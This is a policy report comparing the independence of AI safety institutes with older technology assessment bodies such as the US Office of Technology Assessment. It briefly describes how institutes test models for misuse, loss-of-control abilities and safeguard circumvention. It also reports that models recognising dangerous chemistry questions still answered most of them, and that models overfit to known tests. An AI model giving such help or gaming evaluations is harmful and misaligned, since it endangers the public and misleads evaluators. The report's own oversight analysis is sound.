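# How independent are national AI safety institutes? A comparison with technology assessment bodies

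## What are these bodies, and what does independence mean for them?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and other governments followed within about a year. The institutes check, for example, whether a model would help a novice make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. They report their findings to the government and to the company that built the model. Most institutes have no legal power over these companies, so a finding matters only if ministers, developers and the public believe it. They have less reason to believe it if somebody with a stake in the result could have distorted it, hidden it or stopped the work.

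From the early 1970s until 1995, the US Congress had an agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), that studied the likely effects of new technologies on American society. Several European parliaments set up similar offices, some of which still operate. This report compares the AI institutes with these older bodies mainly because the institutes are too new to have much of a record of their own.

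### Technology assessment

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects, good and bad, to inform public decisions about it. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, was central to developing the idea. According to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a history of OTA, the term first appeared in a public document in 1966, soon after Rachel Carson's book on pesticides and Ralph Nader's on car safety had made the side effects of technology a political issue. Congress created OTA through the Technology Assessment Act of 1972. France's parliament set up an office for the same purpose in 1983, Britain's in 1989 and Germany's in 1990.

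In a 1967 statement, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Daddario asked for studies that would identify a technology's desirable, undesirable and uncertain consequences and describe the risks and benefits of each course of action. He called assessment "an aid to, and not a substitute for, judgment". In 1970, one academic told Daddario's subcommittee that the task was "conceptually impossible", because nobody could trace all the direct and indirect effects of a technology even in hindsight. Others feared that assessment would hold back business and joked about "technology arrestment". Congress never settled the argument, and the 1972 Act doesn't explicitly define technology assessment.

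Congress passed the Act more out of distrust of the executive branch than because of any theory. Its members were voting on missiles, space programmes and energy projects using information from the agencies that wanted the money. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees took expert advice on a programme from the scientists who had conceived it and would spend its budget. In the 1972 debate Representative Chuck Mosher, a Republican, told the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". OTA's founders therefore took independent advice to mean advice from outside the executive, whereas most AI safety institutes are part of their country's executive.

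### How an institute tests a model

The work begins with getting access to a model. No institute can test every model, and the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) says it picks them by estimated risk. It considers how much computing power was used in training, a rough sign of ability, and how accessible the model will be.

An institute needs nobody's permission to test a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it run, because anyone can download it. For example, the US institute evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026, according to a news list from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Commerce Department that houses the institute. To test a closed model before the public can use it, an institute needs the developer's permission, known as pre-release access. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation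 Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) covers agreements between the US institute and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing both before and after release. Such agreements are voluntary, according to the US institute's task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

Next come the tests. The UK institute has concentrated on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, on whether a model can act by itself in ways that escape human control, on effects on society, and on how easily a user can get around the protections that developers build in. Its staff described their methods in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The scheme that they piloted has three tiers:

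- Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Software puts large sets of questions and tasks to the model and grades the answers.
- If the results suggest a worrying jump in ability, staff spend another week or two probing by hand, with some help from outside specialists.
- For the most serious cases, experts spend several weeks trying to draw harmful help out of the model. They may also run an "uplift" study, which compares people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine.

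One recent American question set came from Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems. It worked with the US institute on 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models on the set, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. The result that most surprised the company's research lead was that models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases.

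A good safety score does not prove that a model is safe. Testers can miss an ability because they did not find the right prompt or connect the model to the right tools, and a determined attacker with more time may succeed where they failed. The UK institute admits that it has "a long way to go" before it can claim to measure the full extent of what a model can do. This is one reason it refuses to certify any model as safe.

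The institute then reports to the developer and to government. Developers can use the results to fix weaknesses before release. The AI Security Institute has cited accounts by Anthropic and OpenAI of how British and American testers helped them do this. Officials learn what the newest models can do, and can use this to plan for national security and write rules.

An institute may choose not to publish its results. In 2024 the UK institute said it would publish only "a select portion" of its results and hold back proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. It has since published a report on trends across two years of testing, during which, by its own count, it examined more than 30 advanced models. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives transparency and better public understanding as the reasons for publishing.

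Most institutes cannot block a release at any point in this sequence. The British government ruled it out at the start, writing in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. If a test goes badly, the developer still decides what to do. The EU's AI Office is the exception. Its role under the AI Act gives it a much stronger mandate than the British, American and Japanese institutes have, according to *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024), a summary of a comparative study by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest.

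### Policy studies and product tests

Technology assessment bodies mostly wrote policy studies for legislatures, whereas AI safety institutes test particular companies' products for the executive branch. This difference affects almost every aspect of their independence.

A study for a legislature may annoy one party or committee but please another, and the members who dislike it do not employ the people who wrote it. An institute inside a ministry works for people who have a policy to defend and can usually give it instructions. Bartlett's complaint about experts who would spend the money has a parallel in AI, because without outside testers a government would have to rely on what developers say about their own models.

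A body's independence depends as much on what it studies as on who its client is. A study of the social effects of nuclear power can draw on published research and outside experts, and no single company can prevent it by refusing to help. But a pre-release test of an AI model can't happen unless the company provides access to the model. The result also concerns one named product, sometimes just before its launch, so the company has an immediate reason to contest it.

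A test can lose its value once developers know the questions, whereas a policy study loses little by being published. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test instead of the skill. The UK institute keeps details of its methods confidential for a similar reason, to prevent manipulation. These precautions are sensible, but they make it hard for the public to tell whether officials withheld a result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

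The institutes also work much faster. Critics of OTA thought its reports too slow for the pace of legislation, and the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, have taken about 18 months on average to complete a study. Part of that time is spent on outside review, which protects the report. An institute with a week or two before a launch has little time for similar review.

The two kinds of work overlap. In an early experiment, the UK institute asked a language model for career advice for a teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when the prompt gave the teenager affluent parents, and 13% of the time when the parents were less affluent. Daddario would have recognised this as a question about technology and society. But the institutes spend most of their effort measuring dangers, and they do not usually weigh those dangers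 against benefits or compare policies, which he wanted assessors to do.

### What independence means

The word has shifted its meaning between the two generations. OTA's founders wanted independence from the executive. The UK institute called itself "an independent evaluator" in the same 2024 paper that describes it as part of a government department, and what it evidently had in mind was independence from the companies. Its parent department had likewise promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". Either sense alone is too narrow, because a minister can distort a finding as effectively as a company can. A fuller definition is freedom from four pressures on what a body studies, concludes and reports:

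- Placement: where the body sits in government, and who can give its staff orders.
- Funding: who supplies the money, for how long, and how easily they can withdraw it.
- Industry dependence: reliance on the assessed companies for access, staff, money or political support.
- Partisan exposure: how easily a change of government or of party mood can alter the body's mission, leadership or existence.

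No public body is free of all four kinds of dependence, because someone has to approve its budget and decide which questions it should answer. A body free of all four would be accountable to nobody. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and a body can have plenty of it in one respect and very little in another. Dependence on industry is especially hard for the AI institutes to avoid. Iyer reports a fear of "regulatory capture", in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees, and links this fear to the institutes' need for good relations with the companies to get access to their models. NIST describes the US institute as "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing, a role that encourages cooperation.

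All four pressures can affect what an institute publishes. A minister can order a report held back, a funder can make its authors fear for next year's budget, a company can cite trade secrets or threaten to end access, and a new government can decide that the subject no longer matters. Outsiders may see only that no report has appeared. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the US institute had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The institute is still inviting comments, until February 2027, on draft guidance about measuring uplift. A halt in reports on products while work on methods continues fits several explanations, from political orders to a shortage of staff.

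A body's rules don't fully determine how independent it is. Formal independence depends on rules such as who appoints the head, when a minister may dismiss that person, and whose approval a report needs. A safeguard is a rule or arrangement that makes it harder for a government, party or company to distort, hide or stop an assessment. Independence in practice depends on what happens when a finding is unwelcome. A body with good safeguards may still learn to avoid trouble, and one with none may publish freely for years because nobody powerful has yet minded what it published.

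The same Associated Press story describes the US institute as "an independent division of the Commerce Department". That overstates even its formal independence, because the head of NIST is also the institute's acting director. Two former officials said that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such a request can change whom the staff have to please without changing any written rule. Both officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the institute, so the details remain uncertain. Some observers thought the change might bring the institute more prominence and money, while critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings.

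### Names and dates

The UK institute was the first of its kind and, according to the OECD, the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore. The British and American governments have since renamed their institutes, the American one twice. In this report, "the UK institute" and "the US institute" refer to these bodies under any of their names.

- November 2023: Britain founds the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The United States founds the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST.
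- February 2024: Japan founds its AI Safety Institute.
- 2024: The European Commission sets up the EU AI Office. Singapore, Canada and South Korea found institutes.
- 14 February 2025: The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute and keeps its initials, AISI.
- June 2025: The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under a plan that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in a statement on the Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page.
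- Autumn 2026: The US institute becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop called it "recently renamed" on 28 October, a month after the presidential order in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

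## What protected the Office of Technology Assessment, and why did it close anyway?

OTA opened in early 1974 and closed in September 1995. The law that created it made it hard for one party to take over its work, and this protection held for most of those years. But the law did little to secure the office's funding, which Congress had to approve every year.

### The rules in the 1972 Act

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* made OTA part of the legislative branch, so no president or cabinet secretary could give its staff orders. It put the office under the Technology Assessment Board, whose voting members were six senators and six representatives. Each chamber sent three members from the majority party and three from the minority, regardless of how many seats each party held. The chair alternated between the Senate and the House with each new Congress. A party that voted as a bloc could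 produce a tie, but it needed at least one vote from the other party to order a study or dismiss the director.

The Board appointed the director for six years, three times the length of a Congress, but it could remove the director early, and the Act did not require it to give a reason. A director's security therefore depended more on the Board's even split than on the length of the term. To prevent conflicts of interest, the Act barred the director and deputy director from any other job. They also needed the Board's permission to hold a post in any organisation under contract with OTA.

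A committee chairman could ask for a study, either for himself or at the request of the committee's senior minority member or most of its members. The Board could also ask for one, as could the director after consulting the Board. Because the majority party holds the committee chairs, this arrangement favoured the majority. According to The New Atlantis, OTA offset this with its own rule that it would accept a chairman's request only if the committee's senior minority member agreed.

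The Act gave OTA strong rights to information. Every executive department had to supply data and technical help when the office asked, and the Board could issue a subpoena by majority vote, though it apparently never did. The Act also prohibited OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so the office worked from evidence that others had produced.

OTA's advisory council was one of its weaker safeguards. The Board appointed ten members of the public to staggered four-year terms, and the heads of two other congressional agencies also served. The council reviewed OTA's work only when the Board asked it to. According to the Congressional Research Service, Daddario, who had proposed the office, told a 1977 hearing that Congress had created the council in "a hurried effort" and left its role "ill-defined".

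OTA had to give its findings to the committee that had asked for them. The Act permitted OTA to release them to the public but did not require it to. Secrecy laws could prevent release, and so could the Board if it invoked an exemption in the freedom of information law.

The Act authorised up to $5 million for the first two years and "such sums as may be necessary" after that, which meant the office needed an appropriation each year. Members of the appropriations committees decided the amount, and the Act gave the Board no power over them.

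### How a study was made

Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, a critical paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, counted 15 stages in a full OTA study. The main ones were these:

- Staff discussed the topic with the interested committees and wrote a proposal, which went to the Board for approval.
- A small project team recruited an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labour and consumer groups. The panel usually met three times to criticise the work.
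- The team gathered evidence, hired contractors for large parts of the analysis and wrote a draft.
- Outside reviewers, sometimes as many as 75 to 100, commented on the draft.
- The director and then the Board approved the final text, and OTA released it to Congress, the press and the public.

A study took one to two years and cost about half a million dollars on average.

The project team decided which criticisms from the panel and the reviewers to accept, and neither group could veto anything. But the team had to send the director a memo listing the main criticisms and its responses, and the Board received the same memo with the final draft. Board members of either party could therefore see which of those criticisms the team had rejected.

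In practice the Board rarely used its powers. Its meetings lasted less than an hour on average, because OTA's staff had already settled most disagreements with the members' aides. The request rule also constrained OTA less than it appeared to. OTA's staff often suggested a topic to a committee, which then requested it, and one Senate aide told Warner that OTA was constantly "lobbying" for requests.

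OTA's reports set out policy options with the arguments for and against each, but didn't recommend one. In 1983 a committee asked whether polygraphs, or lie detectors, work. OTA reviewed all the research it could find and ran no experiments of its own. It concluded that the polygraph had no scientific validity for screening employees for security, and that in criminal investigations it did better than chance but made a significant number of errors. Five years later Congress restricted employers' use of polygraphs. In 1994 OTA examined a plan to spend more than $1 billion on new computers for the Social Security Administration, which pays state pensions. Congress used OTA's options to save several hundred million dollars, according to The New Atlantis.

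Listing options kept OTA from having to choose one and let members of both parties use the same report. Some readers found this unhelpful. One leading congressman complained to the New York Times that Congress needed "clear strategic advice" instead.

The full procedure covered only formal assessments. OTA also published shorter background papers, which did not need the Board's approval, and the director could spend up to $30,000 on a piece of work without asking anyone. These exceptions let the office answer quickly, but they also led to its worst dispute with the executive branch.

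### Kennedy, Peterson and Gibbons

The Board's balance did not stop several members from placing their own aides on OTA's staff in the early years, according to political scientist Bruce Bimber's 1996 history of the office, *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*. Bimber thought this hurt the office's reputation among conservatives and among liberals who were not on the Board.

Most of the suspicion fell on Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat who had helped OTA get its first funding and chaired the Board for its first two years. In 1973, the conservative magazine National Review warned that he would turn the office into a "political weapon". Kennedy became chairman again in 1977, and Daddario, OTA's first director, abruptly resigned that May. Press reports said Kennedy had forced him out to make room for a long-time aide. A week later, Representative Marjorie Holt, a Republican,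 quit the Board, complaining that Kennedy dominated it, and a prominent Democratic member accused him of using the office for his own political ends. The columnist William Safire called it "the happy hunting ground for Kennedy apparatchiks". Kennedy denied trying to monopolise OTA, and Daddario denied that anyone had pushed him out. Some critics on the left complained instead that the office was a rubber stamp for the White House.

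The Board replaced Daddario with Russell Peterson, a chemist and former Republican governor of Delaware. The heads of the national science academies had warned Peterson not to take the job unless he could hire and fire his own staff. He began removing the Board members' appointees, and only two members objected, one powerful senator from each party. By Peterson's account, one of them threatened to cut OTA's budget in half, and he replied that he would rather have half the budget "and a credible organization". Peterson won, and from then on the director controlled the staff. The Act had always given the director the power to make appointments, subject to the Board's general policies, but it took a director willing to risk his budget to put that power into practice.

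Peterson then tried to set the office's agenda as well. He asked more than 5,000 outsiders for advice and drew up a list of large, long-term subjects, such as water supply, food and population growth. OTA's advisory council was delighted. Some members of Congress complained that he was neglecting what committees needed, and Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican on the Board, objected strongly to the population study because it would cover contraception. Peterson's own deputy thought he was too committed an environmentalist to run OTA. Peterson resigned in early 1979, after less than a year and a half, partly to end the quarrel with Hatch and partly to take a job he had long wanted at the Audubon Society, a conservation group.

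John Gibbons, a physicist, succeeded Peterson and stayed until 1993, longer than the other directors put together. He kept Peterson's control of the staff but gave up his predecessor's ambition to choose the subjects, so OTA worked mainly on what committees asked for. It consulted all sides and left the choice of policy to Congress. In one of its publications, OTA called itself "a shared resource" for both chambers and both parties. Its reputation rose steadily, and even Warner admitted that it had "slowly won acceptance" on Capitol Hill. OTA gained a good deal of freedom over its conclusions by letting committees choose most of its subjects.

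### The missile defence studies

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to defend against Soviet nuclear missiles. Opponents and journalists called it "Star Wars". OTA expected Congress to ask about it soon, so it hired Ashton Carter, a physicist and former OTA employee, to study whether lasers and similar weapons in space could stop the missiles. A Republican and a Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked OTA to publish Carter's findings before a hearing in April 1984.

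Carter concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to be a basis for national policy. The Defense Department replied that the paper was full of errors, and in June its deputy secretary formally asked OTA to withdraw it. Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside experts: the physicist Charles Townes, a retired Air Force general and a former under secretary of defense. All three told him to keep the paper in print, and he did. Warner dismissed the reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence, but gave evidence of this only for Townes.

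Warner's criticism of how OTA had produced the paper was better founded. It was a background paper by a single contractor, so it had no advisory panel and did not need the Board's approval. It cost $29,700, which was $300 below the amount that the director could spend alone. The Board's members received it one day before a senator released it to the press, although they usually had at least three days. OTA had also not obtained a formal security clearance, even though Carter had attended classified briefings. OTA's own advisory council told Gibbons that it was unhappy with the study and that he should not let this happen again. Newspapers and politicians then wrongly quoted the paper as the office's official judgment.

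Hatch asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate whether OTA had disclosed secrets. Other Republican senators wrote to the FBI, which declined to act without a request from the Board or one of the departments involved. Ted Stevens of Alaska, another Republican on the Board, had already warned that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office by taking up such partisan subjects.

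OTA used its normal procedure for a longer report in 1985. The report was more balanced than Carter's paper, but supporters of SDI still found little in it to encourage them. While it was in progress, Warner had complained that opponents of missile defence outnumbered sympathisers on its advisory panel by about four to one.

Congress then ordered a third study by law, with a classified version and a public one. The advisory panel included people from weapons laboratories and defence contractors, and the SDI programme's chief scientist attended as an observer. OTA delivered the classified version at the end of August 1987. The public version, the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), did not appear until the following May, because the Defense Department had to agree on what it could contain.

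Describing the delay in the report's preface, OTA wrote that the "wheels of bureaucracy" had turned very slowly, "when they turned at all". Talks progressed only after the SDI organisation intervened in late November 1987. Its staff helped OTA revise the whole text into a version both considered safe to publish. The Defense Department still refused to release the last three chapters, which discussed how an enemy might defeat or destroy the system. OTA published the report without them, but printed their tables of contents so that readers could see what was missing and summarised their conclusions in the first chapter. It wrote that the department's position "stifles rational public debate".

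OTA's findings were more careful than the headlines. OTA thought that, on optimistic assumptions, the first phase of the system might destroy between a few and "a modest fraction" of the attacking warheads. It applied this estimate only to the first phase, though The New Atlantis presents it as OTA's verdict on missile defence in general. OTA thought that several more years of research would show whether the more advanced weapons were possible. It was most pessimistic about software, which nobody could test under realistic conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* led with OTA's warning that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time the country needed it. Democrats used the report to argue for a smaller programme. Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, called OTA's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted".

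This was the hardest test of OTA's independence, and the office mostly passed. The Pentagon could not make it retract a paper or change a conclusion. But the Pentagon controlled the secret information that OTA needed to assess it. The 1972 Act required the department to share its information and required OTA to obey the secrecy laws, so the Pentagon could delay publication for eight months without breaking any rule. OTA told readers what the government had removed, although the Act did not require this, and doing so was probably its best defence against the suspicion that officials had edited the findings.

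### The charge of bias

Critics had accused OTA of bias since the Kennedy affair. Donald Lambro, a Washington journalist, argued in his 1980 book *Fat City* that the office studied Kennedy's favourite subjects and always agreed with him. He also called its work "frequently shoddy", in a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes. Four years later, Warner claimed that at least one of OTA's divisions had put discrediting SDI ahead of balanced analysis.

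Later critics objected more to the outlook of OTA's staff than to particular reports. A few former employees told The New Atlantis that the staff was "80 to 90 percent Democratic". One said that analysts who disliked an idea found every valid technical reason why it would be difficult and overlooked the reasons why it might work. Gibbons strengthened the impression of a Democratic leaning in 1993, when he left to become President Clinton's science adviser and took several senior colleagues with him. More fundamentally, Richard Sclove, who wrote about OTA for the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, argued that OTA gave a misleading impression of objectivity, because framing a study requires value judgments.

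There is also evidence against the charge of bias. OTA's reports on deregulation annoyed Democrats, and its reports on industrial policy annoyed Republicans. Warner, who argued that OTA had deliberately distorted its work, still thought its quality controls were, as a whole, as careful as those of the other congressional agencies. His argument rested almost entirely on one paper that had bypassed those controls.

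The claim that the staff shared a political outlook is more convincing, partly because it comes from the staff. The law required OTA's Board to be politically balanced, and OTA tried to balance its advisory panels. But it did not ask job applicants about their politics and had no means of balancing the staff who wrote its drafts. Democrats also controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995, so most of the House chairmen's requests reflected what Democrats wanted to know. OTA could therefore look partisan to Republicans even if it was honest.

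### The closure

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, taking the House for the first time in forty years. They had promised to cut spending, starting with Congress itself. OTA's 1995 budget was about $22 million, roughly one per cent of what Congress spent on itself. The law limited it to 143 employees, but some counts put its staff nearer 200, probably because they included contractors and temporary staff.

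OTA faced closure with half its Board seats unfilled. Under the 1972 Act, the Speaker appointed the House members, and the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted to abolish the office. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House never formally appointed its six members in the new Congress. The Act allowed the six senators to carry on alone, but no safeguard prevented one chamber from leaving its seats empty.

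The bill to fund Congress for 1996 reached the House floor in June without any money for OTA. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican and former businessman, proposed a compromise that would cut the budget to $15 million and move the office into the Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, describes what followed:

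- On 21 June the House voted 228–201 to adopt Houghton's version of a rescue amendment.
- Later that day it rejected the amended text by 213–214. Democrats protested that the Republican leadership had ignored two members who were still trying to vote.
- Republican leaders agreed to cancel the disputed vote, and on 22 June the House approved the rescue by 220–204.

The Senate, however, voted 54–45 against a similar $15 million plan on 20 July, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). The decision then went to a conference committee, a small group from both chambers that settles the differences between two versions of a bill. All but one of the Republicans likely to sit on it had voted against OTA. A week later the committee chose to close the office. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that the members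 accepted the view of Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, that OTA was "a luxury". The office shut on 29 September.

Several Republicans had fought for OTA. In the House they included Houghton, Henry Hyde of Illinois and Curt Weldon of Pennsylvania, who chaired the subcommittee on military research. In the Senate, Hatch and Stevens were two of the six sponsors of the rescue plan. Eleven years earlier, Hatch had asked for an ethics inquiry into OTA, and Stevens had predicted its destruction.

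### Why Congress closed it

The New Atlantis puts much of the blame on partisan grievance. It reports that many leading Republicans still resented the missile defence reports and thought OTA too liberal to fund, although they rarely admitted this in public. A few conservatives had tried to abolish the office in 1993, before the Republicans had a majority, which suggests that some hostility already existed. But the missile defence dispute was probably not decisive, because Hatch and Stevens, who had served on the Board for years and seen OTA's work at close range, were not among its enemies in 1995. Resentment seems to have been strongest among Republicans who knew the office mainly by reputation.

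OTA's slowness was a real fault. Robert Walker, the new Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, later wrote that its reports often arrived after Congress had made its decision. Former employees replied that they worked on "termites in the basement", slow problems that would keep coming back to Congress, and not on the "wolf at the door". The House Appropriations Committee suggested that the National Academy of Sciences could take over part of the work, but the academies' studies regularly took longer than OTA's. Congress could also have told the office to write shorter reports. OTA's last director, Roger Herdman, had already begun to reorganise it for speed.

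In the debates, Republican leaders argued mainly that OTA duplicated other agencies. Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the bill in the House, said that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes, could do the same studies, though he admitted that OTA had "done a good job". A Senate opponent of OTA held up its report on estimates of national health spending and said that it had very little to do with technology (Congressional Record, 1995). This complaint had some merit, because OTA's subjects had spread widely. Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, had already raised it in 1979.

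However, the Senate Appropriations Committee undermined the claim that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. It wanted to close OTA, but it rejected the House plan to move the work to the Congressional Research Service because it considered the two agencies' purposes and methods "quite different". If they were that different, one could not easily replace the other. The General Accounting Office later took up technology assessment, but not until 2002, and on a small scale at first.

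Symbolism is the explanation for the closure that best fits the timing. Dan Miller, a Florida Republican, told the House that it was important to show the public that "we are starting with ourselves", according to the Congressional Record (1995). The bill cut about $155 million from the previous year's spending on Congress, and around a seventh of that came from closing OTA. Abolishing a whole agency also made a better story than trimming several. Congress did not need the money to meet its target. Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, pointed out that the bill was $26 million below its spending limit, a margin larger than OTA's entire budget.

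Republicans wanted a symbolic cut, and Bimber's theory helps explain why they picked OTA. He argued that experts become more or less political depending on whom they serve. A president's adviser serves one person and gains by being loyal. OTA served a Congress in which both parties and dozens of committees had some power over it, so it could survive only by offending none of them. Neutrality was therefore a strategy as well as an ideal. It won the office credibility, but it also meant that no party or faction had won a victory through OTA or expected to. Many members still respected the office when the leadership turned against it, but few needed it.

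A majority of the House and 45 senators voted to keep some version of OTA. That was a lot of support for a small agency that the Speaker wanted to abolish, but OTA lacked supporters among the few people who controlled the final bill. Its neutrality can't be the whole reason, because Congress kept the Congressional Research Service, which was also neutral. The more important difference was probably whom they served. The Research Service answered about half a million questions a year from members of every rank, while OTA worked mostly for committee chairmen. In January 1995 the Democrats who had held those posts lost them, and the large class of new Republicans hardly knew that OTA existed.

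The rescue plans also made OTA compete with other agencies for money. Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) records Packard's warning to the House that Houghton's amendment would take $16.5 million from the Library of Congress and leave a quarter of its new holdings uncatalogued. This gave members who valued both institutions a respectable reason to vote against the amendment.

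Congress never repealed the Technology Assessment Act. The closing provisions in the 1996 funding law covered only severance pay and the transfer of OTA's files, computers and photocopiers. The U.S. Code still provides for the Board, a director with a six-year term, and the right to demand information from executive departments. To reopen OTA, Congress would have to appoint a Board and fund the office.

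## Which other assessment bodies lasted, and what safeguards does the record suggest?

OTA's design remained in use after the office closed. Danish and German politicians studied it before founding their own bodies, and each parliament adapted it to its own needs. In the autumn of 2011, two European bodies lost their parliaments' support within a month of each other. Several others still operate, including one that serves the US Congress.

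*TA Practices in Europe*, edited by Ganzevles and van Est (2012) for a group of assessment bodies and research centres, is the fullest comparison. Many of the contributors worked for the bodies they described, so they knew the details but had little reason to play down the value of their employers' work.

| Body | Host and funder | Who governs it | Who chooses the topics | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
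| Danish Board of Technology (1985) | Self-governing, under the science ministry; yearly state grant | A board without members of parliament | The board | Lost its grant; a private foundation since June 2012 |
| Institute Society and Technology, Flanders (2000) | Attached to the Flemish parliament, which paid for it | Eight members of parliament and eight experts | The board, with requests from parliament | Closed at the end of 2012 |
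| TAB, Germany (1990) | Karlsruhe Institute of Technology; the Bundestag pays under a contract | A Bundestag committee | Committees and party groups propose, the committee decides | Contract runs to August 2028 |
| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands (1986) | National academy of sciences; education ministry pays | Its own board | The board | Took on a second task in 2004 |
| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, UK (1989) | Parliament | Members of both Houses and outside experts | The board | Permanent since 2001 |
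| Assessment unit of the Government Accountability Office, US (2002) | The Accountability Office; Congress pays | The head of the Accountability Office | Mostly Congress | Enlarged in 2019 |

### The Danish Board of Technology

Opposition politicians from the Social Democrats, the Social Liberals and the Socialist People's Party led the campaign for the Danish Board. Their parties had recently helped keep nuclear power out of Denmark, and the politicians wanted parliament to have advice that did not come from the government. The Board became well known abroad for involving ordinary citizens. In its consensus conferences, for example, a panel of lay people questioned experts and wrote its own conclusions.

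At first a parliamentary committee supervised the Board. A 1995 law moved its administration to the science ministry, because the Danish constitution separates parliament from the executive and parliament was not supposed to run its own institutions. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill that later abolished the Board, reprints the 1995 law. The minister formally appointed all eleven members of the governing board, but unions, employers, local councils, research councils and similar groups nominated seven of them. Members of parliament could not sit on it. The governing board decided what to study, and parliament and the government could only make suggestions. This gave the Board more control over its agenda than OTA had. But the Board's grant, 10.5 million kroner (about €1.4 million) in 2011, depended on each year's finance act.

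In 2001 a new right-wing government put the Board on what became known as its "death list" of councils and committees to close. Parliament quickly stepped in to save it, but the Board's budget shrank substantially.

Ten years later, the three parties whose politicians had founded the Board had just taken office as a coalition. On 15 November 2011 they agreed with every other party in parliament to add 300 million kroner to a research reserve and to fund about 3.5% of the increase by ending the Board's grant. In the notes to the bill, the minister gave only one other reason, that closing the Board would open its field of work to others. Nobody had evaluated the Board beforehand, as many of its defenders complained.

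A law had created the Board, so the government needed another law to abolish it and held a public consultation on the draft. Of the 111 responses, 100 criticised the decision and one supported it. Heads of sister bodies across Europe had already protested in an open letter from their network, EPTA (2011). One signatory ran the Flemish institute, which its parliament had decided to close 25 days earlier.

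The protest did not restore the grant, but it led to a compromise. In June 2012 a private non-profit foundation took over the Board's work, with about €1 million from the state to cover the transition. This was possible because the Board already earned about half of its €2.8 million turnover from outside projects, and the foundation expected to run on that income. Politicians cannot abolish a private foundation, but this one depends on the clients who pay for its projects. Ganzevles and van Est's Danish contributors thought it would need a strong code of conduct to stay independent of them.

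Danish politics had become more polarised in the decade before the closure, and the two blocs had less use for advice meant to help them find common ground. Parliament's requests for hearings fell sharply in the last five years, so its members saw less of the Board. Delvenne, Charlier and colleagues, in *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies*, cite an argument by the Danish scholar Maja Horst that official status had "tamed" the Board. By her account, many Danes did not know it existed. Both explanations fit the Board's survival under a hostile government and the later loss of its grant under a friendly one. An open attack in 2001 had mobilised its supporters in parliament, but in 2011 the parties' research spokespeople settled the matter as a small item in a large budget deal, and the supporters reacted only afterwards.

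### The Flemish institute

The parliament of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, founded its institute by decree in July 2000. All parties shared half the seats on the board in proportion to their strength, and experts from science, environmental policy and economic life held the other half. The board set a yearly programme after a survey of new technologies, and parliament's committees could also request studies.

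Parliament also approved the budget, which fell from about €1.5 million to €1.3 million in the institute's last years. Only 3–4% of its money came from elsewhere. According to Ganzevles and van Est's contributors, the risk of cuts or even "sudden death" discouraged the institute from taking a bolder part in public debate. It avoided opinion articles and television interviews, apparently without being ordered to, and relied on its reports and website. Of all the bodies compared here, it is the clearest example of how insecure funding can make an assessor cautious, though its caution did not prevent its closure.

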